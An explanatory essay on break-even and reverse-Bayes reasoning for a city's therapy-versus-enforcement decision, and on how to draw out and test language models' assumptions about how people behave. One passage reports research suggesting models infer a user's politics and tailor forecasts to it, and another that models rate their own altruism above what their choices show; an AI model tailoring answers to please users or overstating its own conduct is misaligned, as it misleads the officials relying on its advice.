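An adviser who would rather not defend a prior can ask which priors would change the advice. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) traces this approach to the statistician I. J. Good, who applied it to extra-sensory perception in 1950. If someone guesses three random digits correctly in a row, the evidence favours extra-sensory perception by 1,000 to 1. Anyone who thought the odds against it were longer than 1,000 to 1 should still think it unlikely, so both sides can see how strong a belief they have to defend.

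For the city, the prior mean at which the advice flips is:

flip point = break-even − (s² / e²) × (study estimate − break-even)

With a prior standard deviation of 5 points, the weak study gives a flip point of 10 − (25/225) × 15 = 8.3 percent. Anyone who expected a reduction larger than this should fund the programme. With a standard deviation of 10, the flip point drops to 3.3 percent. With the strong study and a standard deviation of 5, it is −32 percent, so only someone who had expected therapy to raise violence by about a third or more would still refuse to fund it.

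The adviser uses the flip point only as a threshold, which the city can compare with whatever is known about similar programmes. Some statisticians object that working backwards lets people choose the prior that produces the conclusion they want. That objection would be fair if the adviser adopted the flip point as a belief. One can also work backwards from a language model's recommendation to infer the effect it implies.

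### How long the effect lasts

The calculation so far assumes that the effect lasts one year. The break-even formula multiplies the size of the effect by the number of years at full strength, so doubling either one has the same result. If the effect halves each year, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which adds up to two years at full strength. These figures assume that incidents without the programme would stay at 200 a year, and they leave out the usual discount for later benefits.

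| How the effect lasts | Equivalent years at full strength | Break-even effect | Sceptic (2.5%) | Optimist (21.5%) |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Full for four months, then none | 0.33 | 30% | Rejects | Rejects |
| Full for one year, then none | 1 | 10% | Rejects | Funds |
| Halves every year | 2 | 5% | Rejects | Funds |
| Falls by a fifth every year | 5 | 2% | Funds | Funds |

Someone who expects a small effect that fades slowly should fund the programme, even if someone who expects a large effect that fades within months should not. The length of a study's follow-up therefore matters as much as its headline result. If the invented study stopped after four months, its 25 percent figure is compatible with every row of the table.

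Follow-up can raise or lower the estimate. It lowered the estimated benefit of automatic enrolment in the American pension plans, but in Liberia, Blattman and colleagues found that the effect of therapy had grown.

### Therapy and enforcement

According to a summary of *Cognitive Behavior Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over 10 Years*, discussions of violent crime usually focus on policing and prison, and therapy is a more recent alternative. Suppose the invented city could instead spend $2 million a year on patrols and quicker penalties aimed at the same 200 incidents. To break even, this spending would again have to reduce incidents by 10 percent in each year the city pays.

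Therapy works only if it persuades people to handle confrontations differently and the change lasts after the sessions end. Enforcement requires people to respond to a higher chance of being caught, but only while the patrols continue.

The next table compares three invented advisers over five years. Therapy costs $2 million once, and its effect falls by a fifth each year. Enforcement costs $10 million in total, and its effect stays constant.

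| Adviser | First-year effect of therapy | Effect of enforcement | Net value of therapy | Net value of enforcement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Follower of Adam Smith | 2% | 15% | −$0.7 million | +$5 million |
| Follower of William Godwin | 15% | 5% | +$8.1 million | −$5 million |
| Thorough pessimist | 2% | 5% | −$0.7 million | −$5 million |

The follower of Smith and the pessimist agree about therapy, but one recommends patrols and the other keeping the money. Each option needs its own prior and evidence, and a study of therapy should hardly change anyone's forecast for patrols.

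### What a break-even figure leaves out

Enforcement might cut violence by 15 percent while the police stop thousands of people who have done nothing wrong. The chain has no term for these wrongful stops. The city could put a price on each one, but such prices are often hard to believe. Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, cites a cost-benefit analysis of American rules against prison rape that valued the forcible rape of an adult prisoner at $310,000 or $480,000. He calculates that these figures imply a person would accept an extra one-in-a-hundred chance of being raped each year for about $4,000 more in pay, and he sees no particular reason to trust the estimate.

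Break-even figures also don't show who benefits and who bears the burden. Residents of a few blocks may undergo nearly all the stops while the whole city shares the benefit. Even if the policy works, they may reasonably regard it as illegitimate if the city imposed it without consulting them. A city that considers some methods wrong should exclude them before comparing net values.

Farber also objects to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's case for break-even analysis. Sunstein recommends the method for benefits that are hard to quantify, and thinks it works best when an agency can at least set an upper or lower bound on the benefit. Farber replies that agencies use the method when they can't estimate the benefit reliably, and that their bounds may be no more reliable. Groupthink and wishful thinking can distort both estimates and bounds, and a precise threshold can make a guess look more certain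 than it is.

He also warns against asking only whether an effect will probably exceed break-even. Suppose the city's programme has a 70 percent chance of cutting violence by 4 percent and a 30 percent chance of cutting it by 30 percent. The programme will probably fall short of the 10 percent threshold, but its average effect is 11.8 percent, so on these figures it is worth funding. This problem doesn't arise with the bell curves used above, because their average is also their midpoint.

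A belief about people in general may also be wrong about the people a programme serves. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, by Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, evaluated READI Chicago, which offered jobs and cognitive behavioural therapy to men at high risk of involvement in shootings. Among men referred by outreach workers, a subgroup specified in advance, arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79 percent and victimisations by 43 percent. The declines were concentrated among the men with the highest predicted risk. Subgroup results are more likely than overall results to be due to chance, but these remained statistically significant after an adjustment for multiple tests.

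People's level of risk changes the break-even threshold as well as the programme's effect. Suppose 200 of the invented city's 1,000 people account for 120 of the 200 expected incidents. At $2,000 a person, treating only them costs $400,000, and break-even falls to 3.3 percent. For the other 800, it rises to 20 percent. The sceptic's 2.5 percent is still slightly too low to justify even the smaller programme, but results like those from Liberia and Chicago are a reason to expect a larger effect among the people at highest risk.

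## Drawing the assumption out of a model

A city that takes advice from a language model can do the same arithmetic once it knows what effect the model assumes. To find out, it can ask the model to rate general statements about people, to predict what people will do in a given situation, or to forecast the size of an effect. Only the forecast goes straight into the break-even formula, but the ratings and predictions help the city check whether the model's answers are consistent. If a model forecasts a large effect from therapy but predicts that hardly any man will behave differently afterwards, the city has reason to doubt both answers.

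### Attitude questions

A short questionnaire is the quickest procedure. The statements that the Dutch officials rated treat changeability as a single thing, whereas this version has one statement for each of the four questions inside a malleability assumption:

> Rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Reply with four numbers only.
>
> (a) Men who have committed several violent crimes can become lastingly less impulsive.
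>
> (b) These men commit less violence when police patrol their streets more often, even if their character stays the same.
>
> (c) When a programme that has reduced violence ends, most of the reduction disappears within a year.
>
> (d) Programmes against violence work about equally well for everyone who takes part.

Agreement with (a) suggests an assumption that dispositions can change, with (b) that behaviour responds to circumstances, with (c) that persistence is low, and with (d) that people vary little. A model that rates (a) 2 and (b) 6 is close to Adam Smith's view of people.

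However, the ratings have no units, so a 5 for statement (a) could mean that therapy cuts violence by 3 percent or by 30 percent. Models can also default to the middle of the scale. In a pilot study of altruism reported in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025), every model chose the "balanced" option whenever a question offered one.

Andric then removed the middle option and gave 24 models three tests. In an association test, the models sorted words such as "generous" and "greedy" under self-interest or other-interest. In a questionnaire, they rated 15 statements about their own altruism. In a forced-choice test, they picked a selfish or a generous option in 17 situations, under instructions to act as if advising a friend. All 24 associated good words with helping others, but the strength of the association was only weakly correlated with their choices in the forced-choice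 test (0.22). The correlation between questionnaire scores and choices was slightly higher, at 0.36. With so few models, neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. The confidence interval for the questionnaire runs from −0.04 to 0.66, so its scores may predict choices fairly well or not at all.

The paper's headline comparison, between the 77.5 percent altruism that models claim and the 65.6 percent they show, is weaker than it looks because the two numbers measure different things. The first is an average self-rating of 5.65 out of 7, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, and the second is the share of generous choices. The differences between models are more informative. Grok 4 Fast rated itself at 89 and chose the generous option 56 percent of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated itself at 81 and chose it 85 percent of the time. Anyone who used the questionnaire to pick the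 more generous adviser of the two would have picked the wrong one. Andric studied altruism, not malleability, but the mayor faces the same difficulty, since a model's rating of "people can change" may reveal little about what it recommends.

Psychologists expect a questionnaire to be reliable (it gives consistent results) and valid (it measures what it is supposed to measure). Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, review research that applies psychological tests to language models. They point out that models' answers shift with the wording and context of a question, which casts doubt on the usual assumption that there is a stable trait to measure. They see limited scientific value in studies that only give a model a scale and report its score. A scale designed for people may also measure something else in a model, and if the scale appeared in the model's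 training text, the model may just reproduce a familiar answer. One score is therefore weak evidence of what the model assumes, although a surprising score is a good reason to investigate further.

### Predictions of people's choices

It is harder to answer with a platitude when the question is about what particular people will do:

> A large American company offers its staff a pension plan. New employees have to fill in a form to join. Out of 100 employees hired in the past two years, how many are in the plan? Answer with a whole number.

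In a separate session, the city asks the same question but replaces the second sentence with "New employees join automatically unless they fill in a form to stay out." The difference between the two answers is the model's estimate of the default's effect. At the corporation in the study by Beshears and colleagues, participation went from 37 to 86 percent. A model that answers 70 and 75 percent seems to assume that employees will do what suits them whatever the default is.

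Both versions are necessary because a prediction for one situation gives a level of behaviour, not an effect. The answer should also be a number out of 100. Asking whether a typical employee joins would get a yes both from a model that predicts 60 percent will join and from one that predicts 95 percent. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found that post-trained models matched human answers substantially better when the percentages came from their written answers than when they came from the probability the models gave to each option.

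Famous examples are a problem for this procedure because a model may repeat the pension result from its training text, yet predict a much smaller effect from an unfamiliar default. Changing the country, the product and the details makes repetition less likely, but then there may be no real result to compare the answer with.

Some researchers have the model answer in the role of many individual people, called simulated participants, and count the answers. This takes more runs and requires describing the people, which is difficult.

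### Forecasts with a range

A direct forecast is a model's own numerical estimate of a treatment effect, given a description of the study. For the invented city's therapy programme, the prompt could be:

> A city draws 1,000 men by lottery from a list of people at high risk of violence and offers them eight weeks of cognitive behavioural therapy. By what percentage will the offer change the number of violent incidents involving these men over the next twelve months, compared with men on the list who were not drawn? Give the average effect you expect, and the 10th and 90th percentiles of your uncertainty about the true effect. Leave out the chance error of any one study. Then give the same three numbers for the fifth year.

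Suppose the model predicts a 12 percent reduction, with a range from 2 to 22, which implies a standard deviation of 7.8 points. The programme breaks even at 10 percent if its effect lasts a year, so the prediction favours funding it, but the range implies about a 40 percent chance that it fails to break even. The fifth-year answer shows how much of the effect the model predicts will persist. The prompt asks for the average because the programme's value depends on it, and excludes study error so that the city can use the range directly as a prior.

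The prompt leaves out the programme's cost and the break-even figure, since either might pull the forecast toward break-even. The city wants the model's forecast before the model has reached a conclusion that could bias it.

A forecast can be precise but wrong, and only experiments can show whether it is. It can also have little to do with the model's advice. The model might forecast a 12 percent reduction when asked for a number and recommend patrols when asked for a plan, without using the forecast.

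### Controls

Each question needs a new session. A model computes every answer from all the text so far, including its own earlier answers, and Ye and colleagues note that models adapt to patterns in that text. If the model has just rated violent men as unchangeable, it may forecast poor results for therapy only because it is continuing that pattern. For the same reason, the city should ask for the forecast and the recommendation in separate sessions.

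Because models pick words partly by chance, the city should also run each prompt perhaps twenty times and look at the spread of answers. A narrow spread does not mean that the model's uncertainty about the effect is low, so the city has to take that uncertainty from the range the model gives. In one gambling study, models that reasoned step by step gave the same answer every time in a trial of 1,000 problems, and many of those answers wrongly predicted what people chose.

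The city needs to try several paraphrases of a prompt as well as repeating it, because repetition alone doesn't show how much the answer depends on the phrasing. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) varied the instructions, the wording of the items, the language, and the labels and order of the answers. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), nearly all the open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, tended to favour whichever option came first. Shuffling the options keeps this tendency from being mistaken for an assumption about people.

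Reversed items reveal a tendency to agree with everything. Suppose a model rates both "violent men can change" and "violent men stay as they are" at 6. The second rating is reversed to 8 − 6 = 2, so the average is 4, which looks like a moderate view. The city should report the contradiction between the two ratings instead of the average.

The questions should cover several domains, because a model's view of robbers may differ from its view of savers. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, measured how much data a statistical program would need to predict people as well as a language model does. On an American survey of household finances, this amount was considerable for some economic variables and much smaller for others. The questions should also be of more than one type, because the type can affect the result. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral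 Economics of AI*, gave models from 2023 and 2024 classic psychology questions to answer for themselves. As models became larger or more advanced, their answers about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, became more like people's, while their answers about probabilities and forecasts became more rational.

Finally, the prompt should give no hint of the user's politics. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) suggests that models may infer a user's beliefs and preferences from the context and answer accordingly, which could explain why the most advanced models it tested were the most sensitive to context. A model might give one forecast for a programme when asked "How do we get these thugs off our streets?" and another when asked "How can we support these young men?" Stored memories of earlier conversations can also hint at the user's politics, so the city should switch them off.

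### What predicted choices have shown

Psychologists have recorded people's choices between thousands of gambles, so researchers can compare a model's predictions with what people did. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, used 9,831 of these choice problems from the choices13k dataset, each answered by at least 15 people. Every problem offers two gambling machines with stated payouts and probabilities. One standard of rational choice is to take the machine with the higher expected value, the sum of each payout multiplied by its probability. A 60 percent chance of $10 has an expected value of $6, so by this standard it beats a certain $5.

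In April and May 2024, Liu and colleagues asked five models which machine a person would choose. The table shows the results when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

| | Correlation with the higher expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 0.48 | |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
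| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |

GPT-4o predicted that people would almost always choose the machine with the higher expected value, but they did not. When it had to answer without reasoning first, its predictions were only weakly related to expected value (0.28) and matched people's choices less well (0.48). Reasoning therefore made GPT-4o better at predicting people's choices, but also made it overestimate how rational people are. When asked to predict monkeys' choices, it gave less rational answers, which were closer to the human participants' actual choices.

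Part of the result may come from how the questions were asked. Liu and colleagues wrote in their prompts that the person chooses "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which encourages a model to calculate expected value. They also asked for a single choice, so a model that estimated that 65 percent of people would take the better machine would name that machine every time. They tried asking for percentages too, which weakened the link with expected value but did not bring the predictions closer to people's choices. Even with percentages, a correlation can't distinguish a model that always gives the better machine 65 percent from one that always gives it 95, since both follow expected value perfectly.

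A second experiment suggests why users may not notice. Models and people judged how strongly each of 47 choices, between bags of sweets or between sets of electric shocks, showed that the person choosing liked a particular item. For the sweets, GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with the human ranking, and both were close to the ranking one would infer by assuming the person was perfectly rational. People also assume that others are more rational than those others really are, so an official who reads a model's advice may share its mistake.

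### Newer models

These results come from models that developers have since replaced. The closest thing to a retest is SimBench, which covers 45 models and includes choices13k among its 20 datasets. Hu and colleagues score each model by how much better it predicts people's choices than an even guess does. If 70 percent of people choose the first of two options, an even guess is off by 20 points. A model that predicts 62 percent is off by 8 points, which is 60 percent less error, so it scores about 60. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, most scored below 20, and ten did worse than an even guess. More reasoning time did not help. But the overall score doesn't show whether the errors lean toward rational choice, so it can't confirm or overturn the finding about gambles.

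*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) tests this more directly on somewhat newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to, say, two-thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, their average is about 50 and the best reply is about 33. If the others all pick 33, the best reply is 22, and players who carry this reasoning to its end all pick 0. In an early experiment with people, nobody picked 0 and only 6 percent went below 10, so a low number is a good choice only against opponents who reason well. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models assume more sophisticated opponents than human players do. But the models' own reasoning also had gaps. With only two players the lower number always wins, and the models failed to recognise that 0 can't lose.

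Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), agents built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 reproduced people's status quo bias, the tendency to stay with the option already in place. That bias is one reason pension defaults work, and a model that assumed everyone was rational would not predict it. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports mixed results, with models reproducing the direction of human biases in business experiments but looking more rational than the participants on average.

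Newer models make more rational choices, at least about risk. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) finds that they are increasingly neutral between a gamble and a sure amount of equal expected value, and suggests that they have become better at applying a simple expected-value rule. This is weaker evidence about how they predict other people will behave, since a model can choose rationally and still predict that people won't. But a model asked to predict what people will do may instead work out the best choice and report it as the likely one.

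### Trusting information and incentives too much

Someone who always takes the most valuable option goes wrong only by not knowing the facts or by facing the wrong rewards. An adviser who assumes people behave this way will tend to recommend information and incentives and to see little point in defaults, because changing a form doesn't change what any option is worth. This adviser might have suggested a seminar on compound interest for the American pension plans, but many employees already know they save too little and still don't act on it.

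Liu and colleagues warn that policy recommendations based on simulated choices may mislead for this reason, and compare the problem to the overly rational "homo economicus" of older economics. They did not test any recommendations, so extending their results from gambles to policy is an inference. That inference also doesn't hold for every incentive. To an adviser who goes by expected value, a 5 percent chance of a $200 fine equals a certain charge of $10. People tend to be averse to small risks of a large loss, so the unlikely fine may deter them more than the adviser expects. The adviser's error depends on how the incentive works, so the mayor would have to check the forecasts for fines, information and defaults separately.

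### Training as a source of the assumption

A model could get its view of people from its initial training text or from its later training as an assistant. Liu and colleagues suggest that books and articles present people as more rational than they are because editing removes mistakes. Later training rewards answers that human raters approve of, which may teach a model how people ought to behave.

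*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) separated the two by comparing how well 120 base models and their post-trained versions predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in games lasting several rounds. In the bargaining game, for example, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value each round, and the player who receives an offer accepts or rejects it. Shapira and colleagues gave each model the history of the game and read off its probabilities for the next word. If "accept" had a probability of 0.45 and "reject" 0.30, the predicted chance of acceptance was 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60 percent. They then correlated these predictions with what people did.

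Excluding pairs that gave unusable or very poor predictions, the base model did better in 213 comparisons and the post-trained model in 22, a ratio of nearly 10 to 1. The ratio counts wins, so it does not mean that base models were ten times as accurate. In bargaining, the base model's correlation with people's decisions was typically 0.22 higher among the smallest models and 0.36 higher among the largest, while in simple repeated games the gap was only 0.04 to 0.11. Base models still did better when both versions received identical prompts, and when the prompt asked for a prediction of what a human would do.

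The result reversed in games that people played only once, where post-trained models won 57 comparisons to 14, and in choices between lotteries, where they won 62 to 28. In the longer games, post-trained models won 61 to 32 in the first round of bargaining but lost 82 to 4 from the second round on. Shapira and colleagues attribute this pattern to the history that builds up between players. People bluff, bear grudges and punish an insulting offer at their own expense, and raters seldom reward an assistant for such behaviour. If the explanation carries over to street violence, where shootings are often retaliation for earlier ones, a post-trained model may underestimate retaliation, but nobody has tested this.

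The lottery result makes it hard to attribute what Liu and colleagues found to post-training, since their task also involved gambles and post-trained models predict those choices better than base models do. Still, the two studies are compatible. GPT-4o's predictions became too rational only when it reasoned step by step, and Shapira and colleagues did not let their models reason. A post-trained model could also predict people's choices better than its base version while its predictions still lean too far toward expected value.

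Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, looked at a much wider range of behaviour. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments. They scored each model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what the person did. Lower scores are better, so a probability of 80 percent scores 0.22 and 20 percent scores 1.61. Post-trained models did worse than their base versions in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, at 0.11 SD for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 SD for models trained to reason. But in the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-trained models grew from 0.02 SD in Qwen2 to 0.16 SD in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving. Adding a participant's age, education and other details to the prompt made almost no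 difference, which suggests that richer descriptions may do little to fix simulated participants.

SimBench seems to contradict this, because its larger post-trained models clearly beat their base versions. But Hu and colleagues asked the post-trained models for percentages and read probabilities off the base models, so the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of how the predictions were obtained. They also scored predictions about groups, whereas Binz and colleagues scored predictions of individual responses. Within SimBench, instruction training improved predictions on questions where most people agree and worsened them on questions where people are divided. A city that wants to know what share of men will respond to a programme is usually asking about something on which people are divided.

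Further training can also make a model's predictions about people more accurate. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, a model trained on the results of psychology experiments, predicted responses in new experiments better by 0.28 SD on average. Chiron, a model that Ye, Huo and colleagues trained on human data in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026), predicted individuals up to 28 percent better than leading general models. The improvement may not extend to every task, since Centaur models performed near chance on a new task in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026).

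Comparing a model's base and post-trained versions can provide good evidence that post-training changes what the model predicts about people. The comparison doesn't show which part of the training is responsible, and the direction of the change depends on the task. Outsiders also can't run it on models such as ChatGPT and Claude, because their developers don't release the base versions.

Shapira and colleagues and Binz and colleagues tested whether models predict what people do in a given situation. A malleability assumption is about how much a policy changes what people do, which neither study measured. Suppose that 60 of 100 men retaliate after an insult and that therapy lowers this to 50. A model that predicts 80 without therapy and 70 with it overestimates retaliation by 20 men in both cases but gets the effect of therapy exactly right. If a model instead predicts 61 and 59, it is nearly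 right about untreated men, but it would lead the city to reject a programme that works five times as well as predicted. To find out whether post-training makes models predict larger or smaller effects from policies, researchers would have to ask a model the same questions before and after post-training, each time with and without the policy.

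## Checking the model's assumption against experiments

A city can't check a model's forecast for its own therapy programme until the programme has run, but it can ask the same model to predict the results of finished trials and compare the predictions with the actual results. If the model overestimated the effects of forty earlier programmes, it has probably overestimated the effects of this one too.

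### How to score a set of forecasts

Suppose a model forecasts how much four programmes will reduce violence, and trials then measure the actual reductions. The figures are invented and given as percentages.

| Programme | Model's forecast | Measured effect | Model's error | Error if the forecast is "no effect" | Error if the forecast is the average of the other three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
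| A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4.0 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.3 |
| C | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1.3 |
| D | 16 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4.0 |
| Average | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.7 |

Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Here it is 1. A city that used the forecasts only to choose which programme to try first would correctly pick D. But if each programme breaks even at a 10 percent reduction, a city that believed the forecasts would fund C and D and lose money on both.

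Absolute error is the distance between forecast and result, regardless of which is larger. The model's average error of 5 points means little without a benchmark. Forecasting no effect every time would also give an average error of 5 points, because a forecast of twice the actual effect is off by the same amount as a forecast of zero. Forecasting each programme's effect from the average of the other three has a smaller average error, 2.7 points, even though it ranks the programmes in reverse order.

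The calibration slope shows whether a model exaggerates. It comes from fitting a straight line to the results:

measured effect = a + b × forecast

The slope b is how much the measured effect rises, on average, for each extra point of forecast. Good calibration requires a = 0 and b = 1. In the example b is 0.5, so the city could halve every forecast and get all four right. A slope of 1 isn't enough by itself, because a model whose forecasts were all five points too high would also have a slope of 1.

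Coverage is the share of results that fall inside the model's stated ranges. If the ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, about 80 percent of results should fall inside them. A model could reach that figure by giving every programme the same wide range, so it also helps to check whether its errors are larger where its ranges are wider.

All these scores treat a trial's measured effect as the true effect, when it is only an estimate. If a trial has a standard error of 5 points, even someone who knew the true effect would miss the trial's result by about 4 points on average. Noisy trials therefore make every forecaster look worse and make good and bad forecasters harder to tell apart.

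### Good rankings and exaggerated effects

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, came close to the pattern in the table. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues tested the model in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, published in *Nature* in 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. In a survey experiment, researchers typically show randomly chosen groups different messages and compare their answers to the same questions.

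GPT-4 simulated the participants. Each prompt described a person, a message and a question, and the forecast was the difference between the average simulated answers in two conditions. These forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, put the correlation at roughly 0.85 in a 2024 working-paper version. The correlation stayed high for studies that weren't public by GPT-4's training cutoff, so the model wasn't simply repeating published results.

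But the forecast effects were about twice the real ones, as Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology stresses in a commentary. A city could use such forecasts to choose between two messages, but would have to reduce the predicted effects considerably before deciding whether either message was worth paying for.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested predictions against 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many interventions with the same aim. The correlation was lower across their 606 effects. This result is more relevant to the mayor's office, which also has to choose among interventions with one aim. When topics are unrelated, part of a high correlation may come from predicting which opinions are easy to change, which doesn't help the office choose between two programmes against violence.

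Simulated participants also seem poor at showing that something doesn't work. Hullman and colleagues describe a comparison by Cui and colleagues of 156 experiments in psychology and management. The models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant in people. A model that found an effect nearly everywhere would do well on the first measure, so a government deciding whether to drop a programme needs to know the second.

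### Realistic answers with the wrong effects

A model can predict a policy's effect correctly even when it gets the level of a behaviour wrong. Sometimes a model gets the level right but the effect wrong, which is harder to notice because the simulated people look convincing. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested for this second error with a climate experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Each participant received either no intervention or one of 11, such as a report of the scientific consensus on climate change or a request to write a letter to future generations. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, measured by a task through which participants could earn the planting of up to eight trees.

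Li and Ji gave three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) each real participant's profile, along with any intervention text, and asked them to predict that person's answers. They compared the models with two standard regressions fitted to human data. On a 100-point scale, the models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24.3 to 26.1 points, only slightly worse than the regressions' 23.0 and 23.7. But their estimates of the treatment effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice the regressions' 4.3 to 4.4.

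Across countries, the error in the answers and the error in the effects had a correlation of only 0.10. Noise may explain some of that weakness, because with 62 countries and 12 groups, the average group in a country has about 80 people, which makes the measured effects rough. Noise can't easily explain the gap between the models and the regressions, though, since both are tested against the same rough measurements.

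Choosing a prompt by how realistic the answers look can make estimates of treatment effects less accurate. When Li and Ji added the real answers of six similar people to the prompt, all three models gave more realistic answers, but Claude's error on the treatment effect for action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A team with no trial results to check against would have picked this prompt because its answers looked more realistic.

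Li and Ji trace part of the problem to the model linking belief and action more closely than people do. Among the real participants, the correlation between believing in climate change and earning trees was 0.11. Among GPT-4o-mini's simulated participants, it was 0.39 with the basic prompt, 0.49 with the added examples, and 0.75 with a prompt that made the model reason from a person's values to their beliefs and sense of duty. The interventions' effects on belief and on action were almost uncorrelated in people (−0.03), but had a correlation of 0.82 under the reasoning prompt.

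This is an assumption about malleability, namely that changing people's minds changes what they do. An adviser who relies on it will expect too much from information campaigns. The assumption can't explain all of the errors, because the reasoning prompt that produced the tightest link between attitudes and behaviour also produced the smallest errors in treatment effects, at 5.4 to 5.8 points. It was also hard to correct, since telling the model that behaviour usually changes less than attitudes reduced the error on action by 2 points for one intervention but raised it by 8 points for another.

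Planting trees through an online task still differs from everyday behaviour. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o and four open-weight models to simulate the participants in two field trials, one in rural Ghana and one in Sweden. Both trials had promoted Covid-19 vaccination and checked vaccinations against official records. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants set aside for testing. After extra training on related trials and surveys, the four open-weight models predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

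Batistoni and colleagues then trained the models on a random fifth of the trial, which served as a pilot. More than 80 percent of the predicted vaccination rates now fell within sampling error of the real ones, but the predicted effects repeated the pilot's. In the Swedish pilot, the vaccination rate happened to be only 1.6 points higher in the paid group, and models trained on the pilot alone predicted an effect of 1.6 to 2.8 points. In Ghana, where whole villages tended to vaccinate or not, the models mostly learned the rates of the villages named in the pilot, which did little to help them predict rates in other villages.

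The next table gives the root-mean-square error of these forecasts, the square root of the average squared error, in percentage points.

| Forecast | Sweden (5 treatments) | Ghana (3 treatments) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Models trained on the pilot | 2.3 to 3.0 | 6.1 to 13.3 |
| The pilot's own estimates | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| No effect | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Error that noise in the trial could produce alone | up to 3.5 | up to 14.3 |

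Overall, the models did no better than someone who expected nothing to work. But as the last row shows, noise in the trials could account for errors as large as any of these. It would therefore take many trials of this size, rather than two, to tell whether a model can predict the interventions' effects.

Data from a sample of real people can partly correct simulated answers. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), adjusting simulated answers with a quarter of the human data halved the typical error in individual treatment effects, from 0.224 to 0.112. A city that has already paid for such a sample should ask what the simulation adds. In Sweden, Batistoni and colleagues found that combining predictions with human data was equivalent to adding at most 15 percent more participants, and a regression on four questions about vaccine attitudes gave nearly the same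 gain.

### Forecasts from the study's plan

Vivalt asked newer models to forecast results directly, without simulating anyone. Vivalt turned the plans that economists had registered before running their trials, for 36 papers whose results first appeared in 2026, into 1,459 questions with numerical answers. The topics include school phone bans, rewards for using less electricity at peak times, and support for job seekers. Without web access, each model forecast results only for papers released after its training data ended. For GPT-6 Astra, the most recent model, this left 862 questions from 21 papers.

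| Forecast | Median absolute error (SD) | Mean absolute error (SD) | Mean squared error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |
| No effect | | | 0.040 |

Astra's mean error is almost twice its median because a few forecasts were far off. Astra still clearly beat both benchmarks on squared error, which gives those misses extra weight. Some of its error came from noise in the trials. Where Vivalt could subtract that noise, Astra's mean squared error fell from 0.024 to 0.015.

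Astra's calibration slope was 0.86, and Claude Fable 5's was 0.90. When Astra forecast that one effect would be 0.10 SD larger than another, the actual difference averaged about 0.086 SD, a much milder exaggeration than GPT-4's. The models' 80 percent ranges were also good, containing between 75 and 83 percent of results for five of the six models. Only GPT-5.1, at 65 percent, was clearly overconfident. Wider ranges generally went with larger errors, so a city can treat a wide range as a warning that the forecast may be far off.

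Repeating a request changed Astra's forecast by only about 0.01 SD on average, and no alternative prompt made the models consistently more accurate. A more serious worry is that 611 of Astra's 862 questions came from three papers whose plans already contained findings from a pilot. But Vivalt's main scores weight each paper equally, and excluding these three hardly changed the comparison (0.023 for Astra, 0.038 for the average of the other papers).

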